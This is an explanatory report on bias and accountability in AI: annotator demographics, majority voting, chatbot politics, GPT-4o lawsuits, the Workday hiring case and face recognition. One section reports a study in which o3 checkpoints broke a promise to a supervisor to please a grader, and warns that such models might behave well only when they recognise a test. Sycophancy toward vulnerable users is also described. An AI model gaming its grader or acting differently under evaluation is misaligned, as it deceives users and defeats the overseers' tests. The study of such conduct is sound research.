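Companies also pay people to label examples under written instructions, which ought to produce more careful judgements than a quick thumbs-up, but the labels still depend on who assigns them. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) studied 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled sexist or not by six people. They estimated how the odds of a "sexist" label varied with an annotator's gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, while allowing for differences between tweets and between individual annotators.

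Black annotators had 5.50 times the odds of White annotators of calling a tweet sexist. If a White annotator had a 50 per cent chance of doing so, a comparable Black annotator would have an 85 per cent chance. Annotators who had only finished high school had 0.63 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree, and men and women did not differ significantly.

The figure of 5.50 compares Black and White annotators living in the same region, but all of the roughly 35 Black annotators in the analysis lived in Africa, along with only five White ones. In the same model, annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of calling a tweet sexist that annotators in Europe had. Together, the two estimates imply that a Black annotator in Africa had about 0.31 times the odds of a White annotator in Europe, so the Black annotators in this study were less likely to call a tweet sexist than most of the White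 ones. The data therefore cannot support a general claim about Black and White annotators, though they suggest that background matters.

The content of the tweet mattered far more. Going by the variances Mohammadi and colleagues report, differences between tweets account for about 79 per cent of the variation in labels, and differences between individual annotators for 13 per cent. The researchers attribute 8 per cent to demographic factors, but on their own figures this is the residual, the variation that tweets, annotators and language leave unexplained, so it does not measure the influence of demographics. A developer who recruited annotators with the right mix of ages and ethnicities would still face large differences between individuals.

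Some developers tell a chatbot to label text as if it were, for example, a 50-year-old Latino woman with a master's degree, hoping to get varied judgements more cheaply. Mohammadi and colleagues tried this with four models and found little or no benefit. GPT-4o's accuracy on the English tweets fell from 76 to 75 per cent, and a large Llama model's accuracy on the Spanish tweets fell from 64 to 58 per cent.

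### What majority voting does to disagreement

When annotators disagree, developers often keep the majority's answer and discard the rest. Suppose 30 per cent of people find a certain kind of comment hostile. If three people chosen at random judge each comment, the majority will mark 22 per cent of the comments as hostile. With eleven people per comment, the share falls to 8 per cent. Using more annotators per comment makes the labels more consistent, but a model trained on them learns that almost nobody finds these comments hostile.

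Voting is meant to remove random error, and it does so if the 30 per cent are careless readers. But if they are mostly members of the group that the comments insult, it removes the judgement of the people best placed to recognise the insult.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that the second case is common in subjective tasks such as judging whether a comment is toxic. They also criticise the usual measures of agreement between annotators, because a team can improve its score by dropping the people who dissent and then report the result as better data. One alternative they describe lets a developer choose a "jury" of annotators with a particular make-up and predict how it would decide. Changing the make-up altered 14 per cent of decisions about toxicity, which would be a large number on a platform that handles millions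 of comments.

Some evidence also favours the majority. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, asked six paid German speakers to judge whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Agreement among them was moderate, between 0.43 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An independent expert who had not seen the labels agreed with the majority on 88.3 per cent of a sample of 120 comments, and on 96.3 per cent of those where the annotators had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than they agreed with one another. The majority had evidently captured something that single annotators often missed. However, one expert cannot show whose view the majority left out, and a panel of six may include nobody from the group under attack.

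Some of the disagreement came from the wording of the task. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators a single broad question and got very low agreement. They then split it in two, asking whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. Agreement improved, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about the portrayal. When annotators disagree, developers should therefore check the wording of the question before assuming the annotators are at fault.

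Developers increasingly use language models to label data. GPT-5.2 labelled about 26,000 comments for $28, whereas human labels for 5,000 comments cost $416. When tested against the human majority, smaller classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on human labels. But every label now comes from one model, so any mistaken assumption in that model is repeated across the whole dataset. People still supplied the standard for this test, but Munir and colleagues warn of a closed loop in which models produce the labels and other models check them.

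Preference training has an effect similar to a majority vote. Because 45 per cent of raters preferred candour, the reward model scores candid answers only slightly lower than the others, but tuning can still reduce them to 2 per cent of the chatbot's answers.

### Chatbots and the politics of their makers

The companies that raters work for also choose the training text and write the rules. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots from different makers differ politically. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, mostly politicians and military figures, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations each model supported. They avoided asking the models for their opinions because small changes in the wording of such questions alter the answers.

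Each model wrote its description without any hint of the purpose. In a new conversation, the researchers gave the same model its own text and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They had also given the people 61 kinds of tag, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. They converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged them for everyone with the same tag. A model that generally writes warmly about environmentalists would get a high average for environmentalism.

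The models' answers clearly varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and the environment. In Arabic, they tended to favour advocates of free markets. Answers in Chinese were more favourable to supporters of China, and answers in Russian were more critical of the West.

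The maker's region mattered too. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and rated people associated with equality and human rights lower, while Western models rated them higher. When Buyl and colleagues compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese, the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini gave higher ratings to people with progressive causes, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to those who stressed national sovereignty.

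These were models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how any current chatbot leans. The method also relies on each model to judge the tone of its own writing. Buyl and colleagues decline to call the differences bias because, they argue, there is no neutral position from which to measure it. Co-author Tijl De Bie told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that the effects may be small in isolation but substantial given how many people will use the models.

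### Makers or training text?

The study's design cannot establish that the creators are responsible, although its title suggests they are. A Chinese company probably trains on more Chinese text than an American company does, and that text may favour Chinese leaders even if the company never decided to favour them. Buyl and colleagues reason that the text available in each language cannot be the whole explanation, because models from different regions also differ. But the company choices that might explain the rest include which texts to train on, so the two explanations overlap. The researchers did not try to identify the causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

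A more direct test compares a model before and after post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of models from seven companies, four of them Chinese, two American and one French. They described disputes between two countries, for instance one in which an air force shoots down a foreign military plane, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries to cancel out any tendency to choose the first answer.

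Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, all three models from Western makers were less favourable to China, and three of the four from Chinese makers were more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen changed the most, going from roughly even odds of siding with China to odds of about 18 to 1.

This points towards decisions made in post-training, but the evidence is weaker than the title implies. With only seven companies, a split of six to one could easily arise by chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also counts the size of each shift gives a stronger result (p = 0.032). All the models were small, and Qwen was the only Chinese one that ended up clearly on China's side. Bladon and Bent also accept that the earlier versions may have had leanings that their questions did not detect, in which case post-training revealed a preference instead of creating it.

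A shift during post-training is not necessarily intentional. Post-training uses its own text and ratings, and a company could produce a national slant simply by hiring raters in its own country. The next section describes an experiment that separates the influence of programmers from that of data more cleanly, though for a simpler kind of prediction.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Training made GPT-4o's flattering answers more common because they earned more reward. Reinforcement learning may also teach a model the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The grader in their experiments was an automated program rather than a human rater.

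A model that follows its developer's wishes behaves identically to one that follows its grader as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's leadership valued honesty while the grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior had to come from what they had learned about the grader and the leadership.

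The researchers used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On a set of 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

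The gap is more informative than the separate rates because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length, which seems to have made the models more honest overall. The versions tested also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The experiment therefore shows that training for ability alone can push a model toward deceiving its users to please a grader, but not that ChatGPT does so.

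OpenAI's promise to let bad test results block a launch may not block a model that adjusts to whatever it has learned about the grader. Such a model might behave well in any test it can recognise as a test, and differently elsewhere. Testers could have caught the flattery in GPT-4o with a suitable test, because that model flattered everyone.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by one of the organisations representing the family, alleges that ChatGPT validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but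 did not end them because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety. The family also argues that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, since it already blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims. The first two are for strict product liability, on the grounds that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. The complaint also alleges negligence, in case the court requires proof of fault. (A later section covers product liability and its application to software.)

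The suits over GPT-4o concern the model's design and the way OpenAI released it in May 2024, not just the faulty update, which lasted only a few days. The Raines' lawyer told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman had rushed out a dangerous version to beat competitors. OpenAI's account of the update may help the plaintiffs, because the company acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreement and that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy earlier, but the account does not establish that sycophancy caused any particular death.

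In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Neither point settles the case. More than 100 referrals show that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger, which is consistent with the family's complaint that it kept talking. A history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show that the chatbot changed the outcome, but users with that history are also most at risk from a chatbot that validates whatever they say.

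Other families have made similar claims. A suit filed in December 2025 over a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, alleges that an already mentally unstable man encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after the launch of GPT-4o, Fortune (2025) reported. Another, over the death of a man named Joshua in August 2025, accuses OpenAI of bypassing meaningful safety testing, according to Tech Justice Law. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a suit over two deaths, ruling that parallel state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not decide who was responsible.

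By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Thirty of the suits were new and concerned a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and on October 14 eight more states sued in their own courts. The eight allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, its reminders to take breaks and its protections for younger users. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits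 Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one argument made in eight courts than to eight independent findings.

Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. By December 1, the San Francisco Superior Court had 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that the families there still don't know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

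## Hiring software and the lawsuit against Workday

An employer that wants a program to judge job applicants needs examples of good ones, and the easiest to find are the people it has already hired. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes a program that a team at Amazon had been building since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The program learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, Recruiter, 2018), so the company's past recruitment in effect supplied the labels.

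By 2015 Amazon knew that the program did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in a women's society or college, and favoured "masculine" language. Amazon made the program treat such terms as neutral, but could not be sure that it would not learn other ways to discriminate. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* explains that Amazon had abandoned the project for this reason by early 2017. Removing one clue had left others, as it did when the word "south" was removed from the invented bank's records.

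### Biased programmers or biased data

There are two common explanations for cases like Amazon's. One is that the data record an unequal world and the program copies it. The other is that programmers are an unrepresentative group who pass their own prejudices on to what they build. The first problem calls for better data, and the second for different or better-trained programmers. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested both explanations in a randomised experiment.

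About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict a person's score in a maths test from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most were taking a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. Their data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, in which people sit a standardised test. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people outside its training data, about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers had these people's real scores, so they could measure errors without relying on anyone's opinion. They also asked for predictions about applicants who were identical except for gender.

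The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups. Within each group they also varied the rewards for good performance.

| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Training data from an unrepresentative sample | The comparison group |
| Training data without that flaw | Less bias |
| The flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased | Better accuracy, mainly because predictions varied less and not because bias fell |
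| The flawed data, the reminder and a short guide to correcting for a skewed sample | Less bias from engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it and did worse than those with only the reminder |

The flaw in the data was a realistic one, because an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them.

Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. However, a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' own behaviour. Those with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to the rewards, because an extra hour of work achieved more. Bonuses for fair predictions are therefore likely to achieve less when a manager supplies poor data.

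The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers who showed less bias in a psychological test of how readily they associated men with careers wrote less biased programs. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the results provide little evidence about those groups.

A mixed team still had an advantage, because two men's programs tended to make the same mistakes. If the errors of two programs each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the error of their average has variance

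v × (1 + ρ)/2

Averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions in the experiment. Averaging helps more when the two programs' errors are less correlated. In an invented example, it cuts the variance of the errors by 10 per cent if the correlation is 0.8 and by 30 per cent if it is 0.4. But it cannot remove an error that both programs learned from the same data.

The researchers made some of the most important choices before the experiment compared programmers and data. They set the target, a test score that leaves little room for dispute. The engineers could not repeat the mistake behind Impact Pro, whose developer chose the wrong target, or the one behind Amazon's program, which learned from past recruitment. People also choose how to collect data, so they may still be responsible for errors that a study traces to the data.

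It also provides little information about the software employers use today. The engineers built small programs for one task, but a recruiter can now ask a general-purpose language model to rank CVs without anyone training it on that employer's data. *BiasLab* (2026) cites research by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that screened CVs favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of cases, and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with White men. An employer that uses such a model can discriminate without having chosen its training data or employed its programmers.

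### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Most companies that sell hiring software say that a person makes the final decision. That protects applicants only if the person notices when a recommendation is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study by Caliskan and others at the University of Washington, tested this by having people choose between job applicants with and without recommendations from an AI that preferred applicants of one race. Without the AI, they selected applicants from each group at equal rates. With its recommendations, they chose the favoured applicants up to 90 per cent of the time, according to *BiasLab*.

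The equal rates suggest that neither the applicants' CVs nor the participants' own preferences explain the result. The participants took on a bias they had not shown without the AI. The 90 per cent figure is the highest the researchers observed, so it does not describe the average reviewer, and people in an experiment do not have to work with whoever they pick. Professional recruiters may know the job better and read applications more carefully, but they may be less careful when they have several hundred to read in a morning.

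When the applicants on a shortlist are about equally good, the person choosing has no obvious reason to overrule the software, so following its recommendation can seem harmless. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists. An employer could check for it by hiding the recommendations for a random sample of applications and comparing who gets through with and without them.

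The doctors who reviewed Impact Pro's middle scores also corrected little of its bias, even though they had medical knowledge and real patients to consider. Together, the two results suggest that human review is a weak safeguard when nobody measures what it achieves.

Workday, a Californian company, is the defendant in the best-known lawsuit over hiring software. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Its defence relies on human review. It told Fortune in 2025 that its AI tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep "full control and human oversight".

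### Derek Mobley's claim

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and has been rejected every time. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised his examples in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Hewlett Packard rejected him for a post whose requirements, he alleges, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

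Mobley's CV does not state his race or age, but shows he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He alleges that Workday's tools can infer both from such details, that they learned from biased data, and that the personality tests some employers required put people with depression at a disadvantage. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday uses data on employers' existing staff to teach its AI what a desirable applicant looks like, which would repeat Amazon's mistake. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The company says its tools only compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asked for.

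How much can 100 rejections prove? The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each application had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of failing 100 times in a row would be

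(1 − 0.076)^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,700. Among a million people who each sent 100 applications, some 370 would fail every time by luck alone. The chances are not independent either, because one person sends much the same CV to every employer, and a weak CV fails repeatedly without any discrimination. Mobley's experience is a reason to examine the software, but it cannot establish what the software did.

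### The vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley relies on three federal laws that prohibit discrimination based on race and sex (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), age (the Age Discrimination in Employment Act) and disability (the Americans with Disabilities Act). These laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither because it only sells software.

On July 12, 2024, Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers. But each of the three laws defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have given it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. The early-morning rejections supported his allegation, as did Workday's website, which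 advertised that its software could move candidates forward or reject them automatically.

Lin limited the rule to vendors whose software helps choose whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable. Workday's tools allegedly do help choose whom to hire, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Workday's liability may therefore depend on how its features work and how employers use them, which the court could not decide at that stage.

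At the hearing, Lin asked Workday to consider a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to customers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for a deliberate act. The law itself would create this responsibility gap, since the vendor is clearly to blame.

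Workday replied that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but not the agents themselves. It also argued that any gap was for Congress to fill. Lin found that Workday had raised the point about agents too late, and that it also conflicted with the wording of the laws. She relied on rulings by appeals courts in other parts of the country. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the Californian court, had never ruled on whether an outside company can be liable in this way, so a higher court could still disagree.

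Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate. Mobley argued that the company knew of its tools' effects, but Ninth Circuit case law distinguishes knowing about an effect from intending it. The case has since rested on disparate impact.

### Proving disparate impact

Plaintiffs who claim disparate impact do not have to prove a motive. According to Lin, they must show a significant disparity that harms a protected group, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. The evidence usually begins with selection rates, the share of applicants in each group who advance.

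| Invented example | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed the software's screen | 180 | 72 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 18% |

The women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a harmful effect. Here, 96 women would have to succeed for the ratio to reach 0.8.

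A gap can also arise by chance, so experts compare it with the variation that luck would produce. If p is the overall selection rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women, then

z = (difference in rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

In the example z is 4.3, and courts commonly treat a value above two or three as too large to attribute to chance. Suppose that at a smaller employer, 18 of 60 male applicants and 7 of 40 female applicants pass. The rates are almost the same as before, but z is only 1.4. A woman who sued that employer alone would struggle to prove discrimination, even if the software had disadvantaged women in the same way at every employer that used it. This is one reason Mobley wants a single case about Workday's software instead of separate cases about each employer.

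Pooling data from different employers can mislead too. In the next example, men and women have the same chance at each employer, but more of the women apply to the one that is harder to get into.

| Invented example | Men who passed | Women who passed | Rate for both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 50% |
| Employer Y | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 10% |
| Together | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | |

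The pooled figures suggest severe discrimination where none exists. An expert can avoid the error by comparing men and women within each employer and then combining the results, but this requires detailed data from every employer.

Even if a plaintiff proves a disparity, an employer can defend the practice under Title VII by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can respond that a less discriminatory practice would have served the same purpose. The defense is easier in an age case, where the defendant needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

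### From one applicant to a collective

On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. It is open to anyone aged 40 or over who has applied for a job through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, and was "denied" an employment recommendation. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

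Workday argued that the group had no members, because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's own description of a feature called Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Someone with a "low" score could count as having been denied a recommendation even if a recruiter made the final decision. If reviewers defer to recommendations as often as participants did in the University of Washington experiment, the practical difference between advising and deciding is too small to support Workday's defence.

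The company also argued that the applicants had too little in common, because employers can switch the AI features on or off and applicants differ in their qualifications and success rates. Lin replied that all of them raised the same question of whether the AI system disadvantages people over forty. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants could seek an order to stop the practice without showing that they would have got the job, though they might have to show more to claim money.

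Workday warned that the case could become enormous. By its count, employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, and a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin answered that the definition would exclude many of them and that a company could not avoid notifying people merely because the alleged discrimination was widespread. More than 15,000 people have joined. (Rejection of one person by many employers that use similar systems is a separate kind of harm, which the section on Robodebt takes up.)

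The threshold at this stage was low. Lin relied mainly on the plaintiffs' allegations and left the evidence for later. The decision was "preliminary" and "procedural", as a Workday spokesperson told KEYT.

### Bias tests that the plaintiffs cannot see

Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data from its bias tests, which might have shown whether the company was right. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the data was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results.

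The privilege is reasonable in that a company that had to hand every unfavourable test to its opponents might stop testing. But the ruling leaves Workday free to tell the public that its tests are reassuring while the people suing it cannot check them. In Bovens's terms, the company has given an account of its conduct, but the forum cannot question what it says about the tests. The plaintiffs can still try to measure the software's effect themselves if they can obtain suitable data on applicants.

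### California law and signs of illness

The plaintiffs also rely on California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act does not protect people outside California who apply for jobs in other states and countries. On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected this argument because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported. Workday had not disputed that it designed, trained and operated the tools there, according to HR Dive. If the ruling stands, the act could cover applicants outside California, because its reach would depend on where the software's maker operates rather than where the job is.

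Lin also let a disability claim go ahead. A plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer alleges that the software screened her out using signs such as gaps in her employment history. People who have had long medical treatment are more likely to have such gaps, so a program could disadvantage them without ever receiving a diagnosis, much as Amazon's program disadvantaged women through the names of their colleges. Workday replied that the claims were false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". That does not settle the matter, because an unbroken work history can be both a qualification and a sign of good health.

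Lin dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the correct procedure to add it.

### Workday's filings of November 2026

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and, in a second filing, asked Lin to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

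Workday says that it only supplies the software and rejected no one itself. It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday acted as an agent only job by job. The proposed classes would cover millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. The dispute also involves three different features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them.

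This argument is stronger than the one about whether the software recommends anyone. If the features were trained on different data, one may have a bias that another lacks, and "Workday's AI" may not be a single practice with a single effect. The plaintiffs would then need evidence about each feature. In 2025 Lin held that the court could decide once, for everyone, how the system works, but she expressly allowed Workday to present evidence that the system does not operate in a unified way.

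Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 members of the age collective. The plaintiffs said in their declarations that they were rejected or got no answer both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the AI features and from nearly 500 that had not.

Those numbers partly support Workday. Fewer than one in five of these employers had used a disputed feature, so many applications were never subject to one. But the members typically say that they applied for many jobs. If someone applied to ten of these employers at random, the chance that at least one had switched on a feature would be about 87 per cent, though that employer may not have used it for the job in question. To show that a particular person's application received a score, the plaintiffs have to obtain records that Workday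 hosts for its customers.

The comparison of outcomes is much weaker. People join a case like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts will consist mostly of rejections whether or not the software was involved. A useful comparison would include all applicants, even successful ones, and test whether older applicants did worse relative to younger ones at employers that used the features than at employers that didn't.

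According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. This is a serious problem for an age claim that depends on statistics. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age, but estimates based on them would miss people who leave the year off their CV, as some of the plaintiffs did.

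Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If Lin breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their age claims individually, which few rejected applicants could afford to do against a large company. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The federal government used to be on Mobley's side. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes how the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, had made AI a priority and supported the theory that a vendor can be an employer's agent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. That September the EEOC moved to close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. The health department's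 removal of disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in July 2026 was part of the same policy change.

The order's main argument is that the doctrine pushes employers towards racial balancing. On this view, an employer who can be sued over unequal results has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the results are equal enough to avoid a suit, and so to treat individuals unequally. Supporters reply that an employer can keep a practice that produces unequal results if it can justify the practice. With software, the doctrine also covers cases that a ban on intentional discrimination cannot, because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. After Lin dismissed the intent claim against Workday, the doctrine was the plaintiffs' only remaining route under federal law.

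An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The age law is less explicit. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that it lets employees but not job applicants bring such claims, but Lin ruled in March 2026 that applicants can, HR Dive reported. The practical loss is in investigation, because a federal agency can demand a company's records before anyone sues, whereas an applicant often does not know that an employer used AI. Some states are moving the other way. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

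### A claim that does not depend on bias

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a suit filed in California in January 2026, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 rather than on disparate impact. Eightfold AI sells software that scores how well applicants suit a job. The plaintiffs, who had applied for jobs through it, argue that these scores are consumer reports under the act, which is best known for regulating credit files but also covers reports that a company prepares on people for use in hiring. An employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain such a report, get permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The applicant can then dispute mistakes.

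Under this theory, the plaintiffs do not need selection rates or data on anyone's race or age. They have to show that Eightfold compiled reports the law covers and did not meet the law's requirements. If they succeed, applicants could see their scores and challenge wrong information, which Mobley could not do when his rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m. However, the theory does not address biased scores that are properly disclosed, and applicants who see only their own reports cannot tell how the software treats other people.

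The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from beyond their applications, as a credit bureau does about borrowers. Eightfold has said that it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. By that account, it looks more like a tool for reading an employer's own files than an agency that reports on strangers.

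## Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition software to look for an unknown suspect's face among photographs of known people. If it picks out the wrong person, officers may arrest someone who was nowhere near the crime. NIST regularly tests the face recognition algorithms that developers submit and publishes each one's error rates by sex, age and region of birth. Outsiders therefore know much more about where these systems fail than they do about Workday's software, whose bias tests they cannot see.

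### From a photograph to a match

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how face recognition works. The software finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network then converts the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should be much the same for any photograph of that person. The network is trained on photographs labelled with people's identities, but these usually include none of the people it is later used on.

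To compare two faces, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors. One common method, for vectors scaled to length 1, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …

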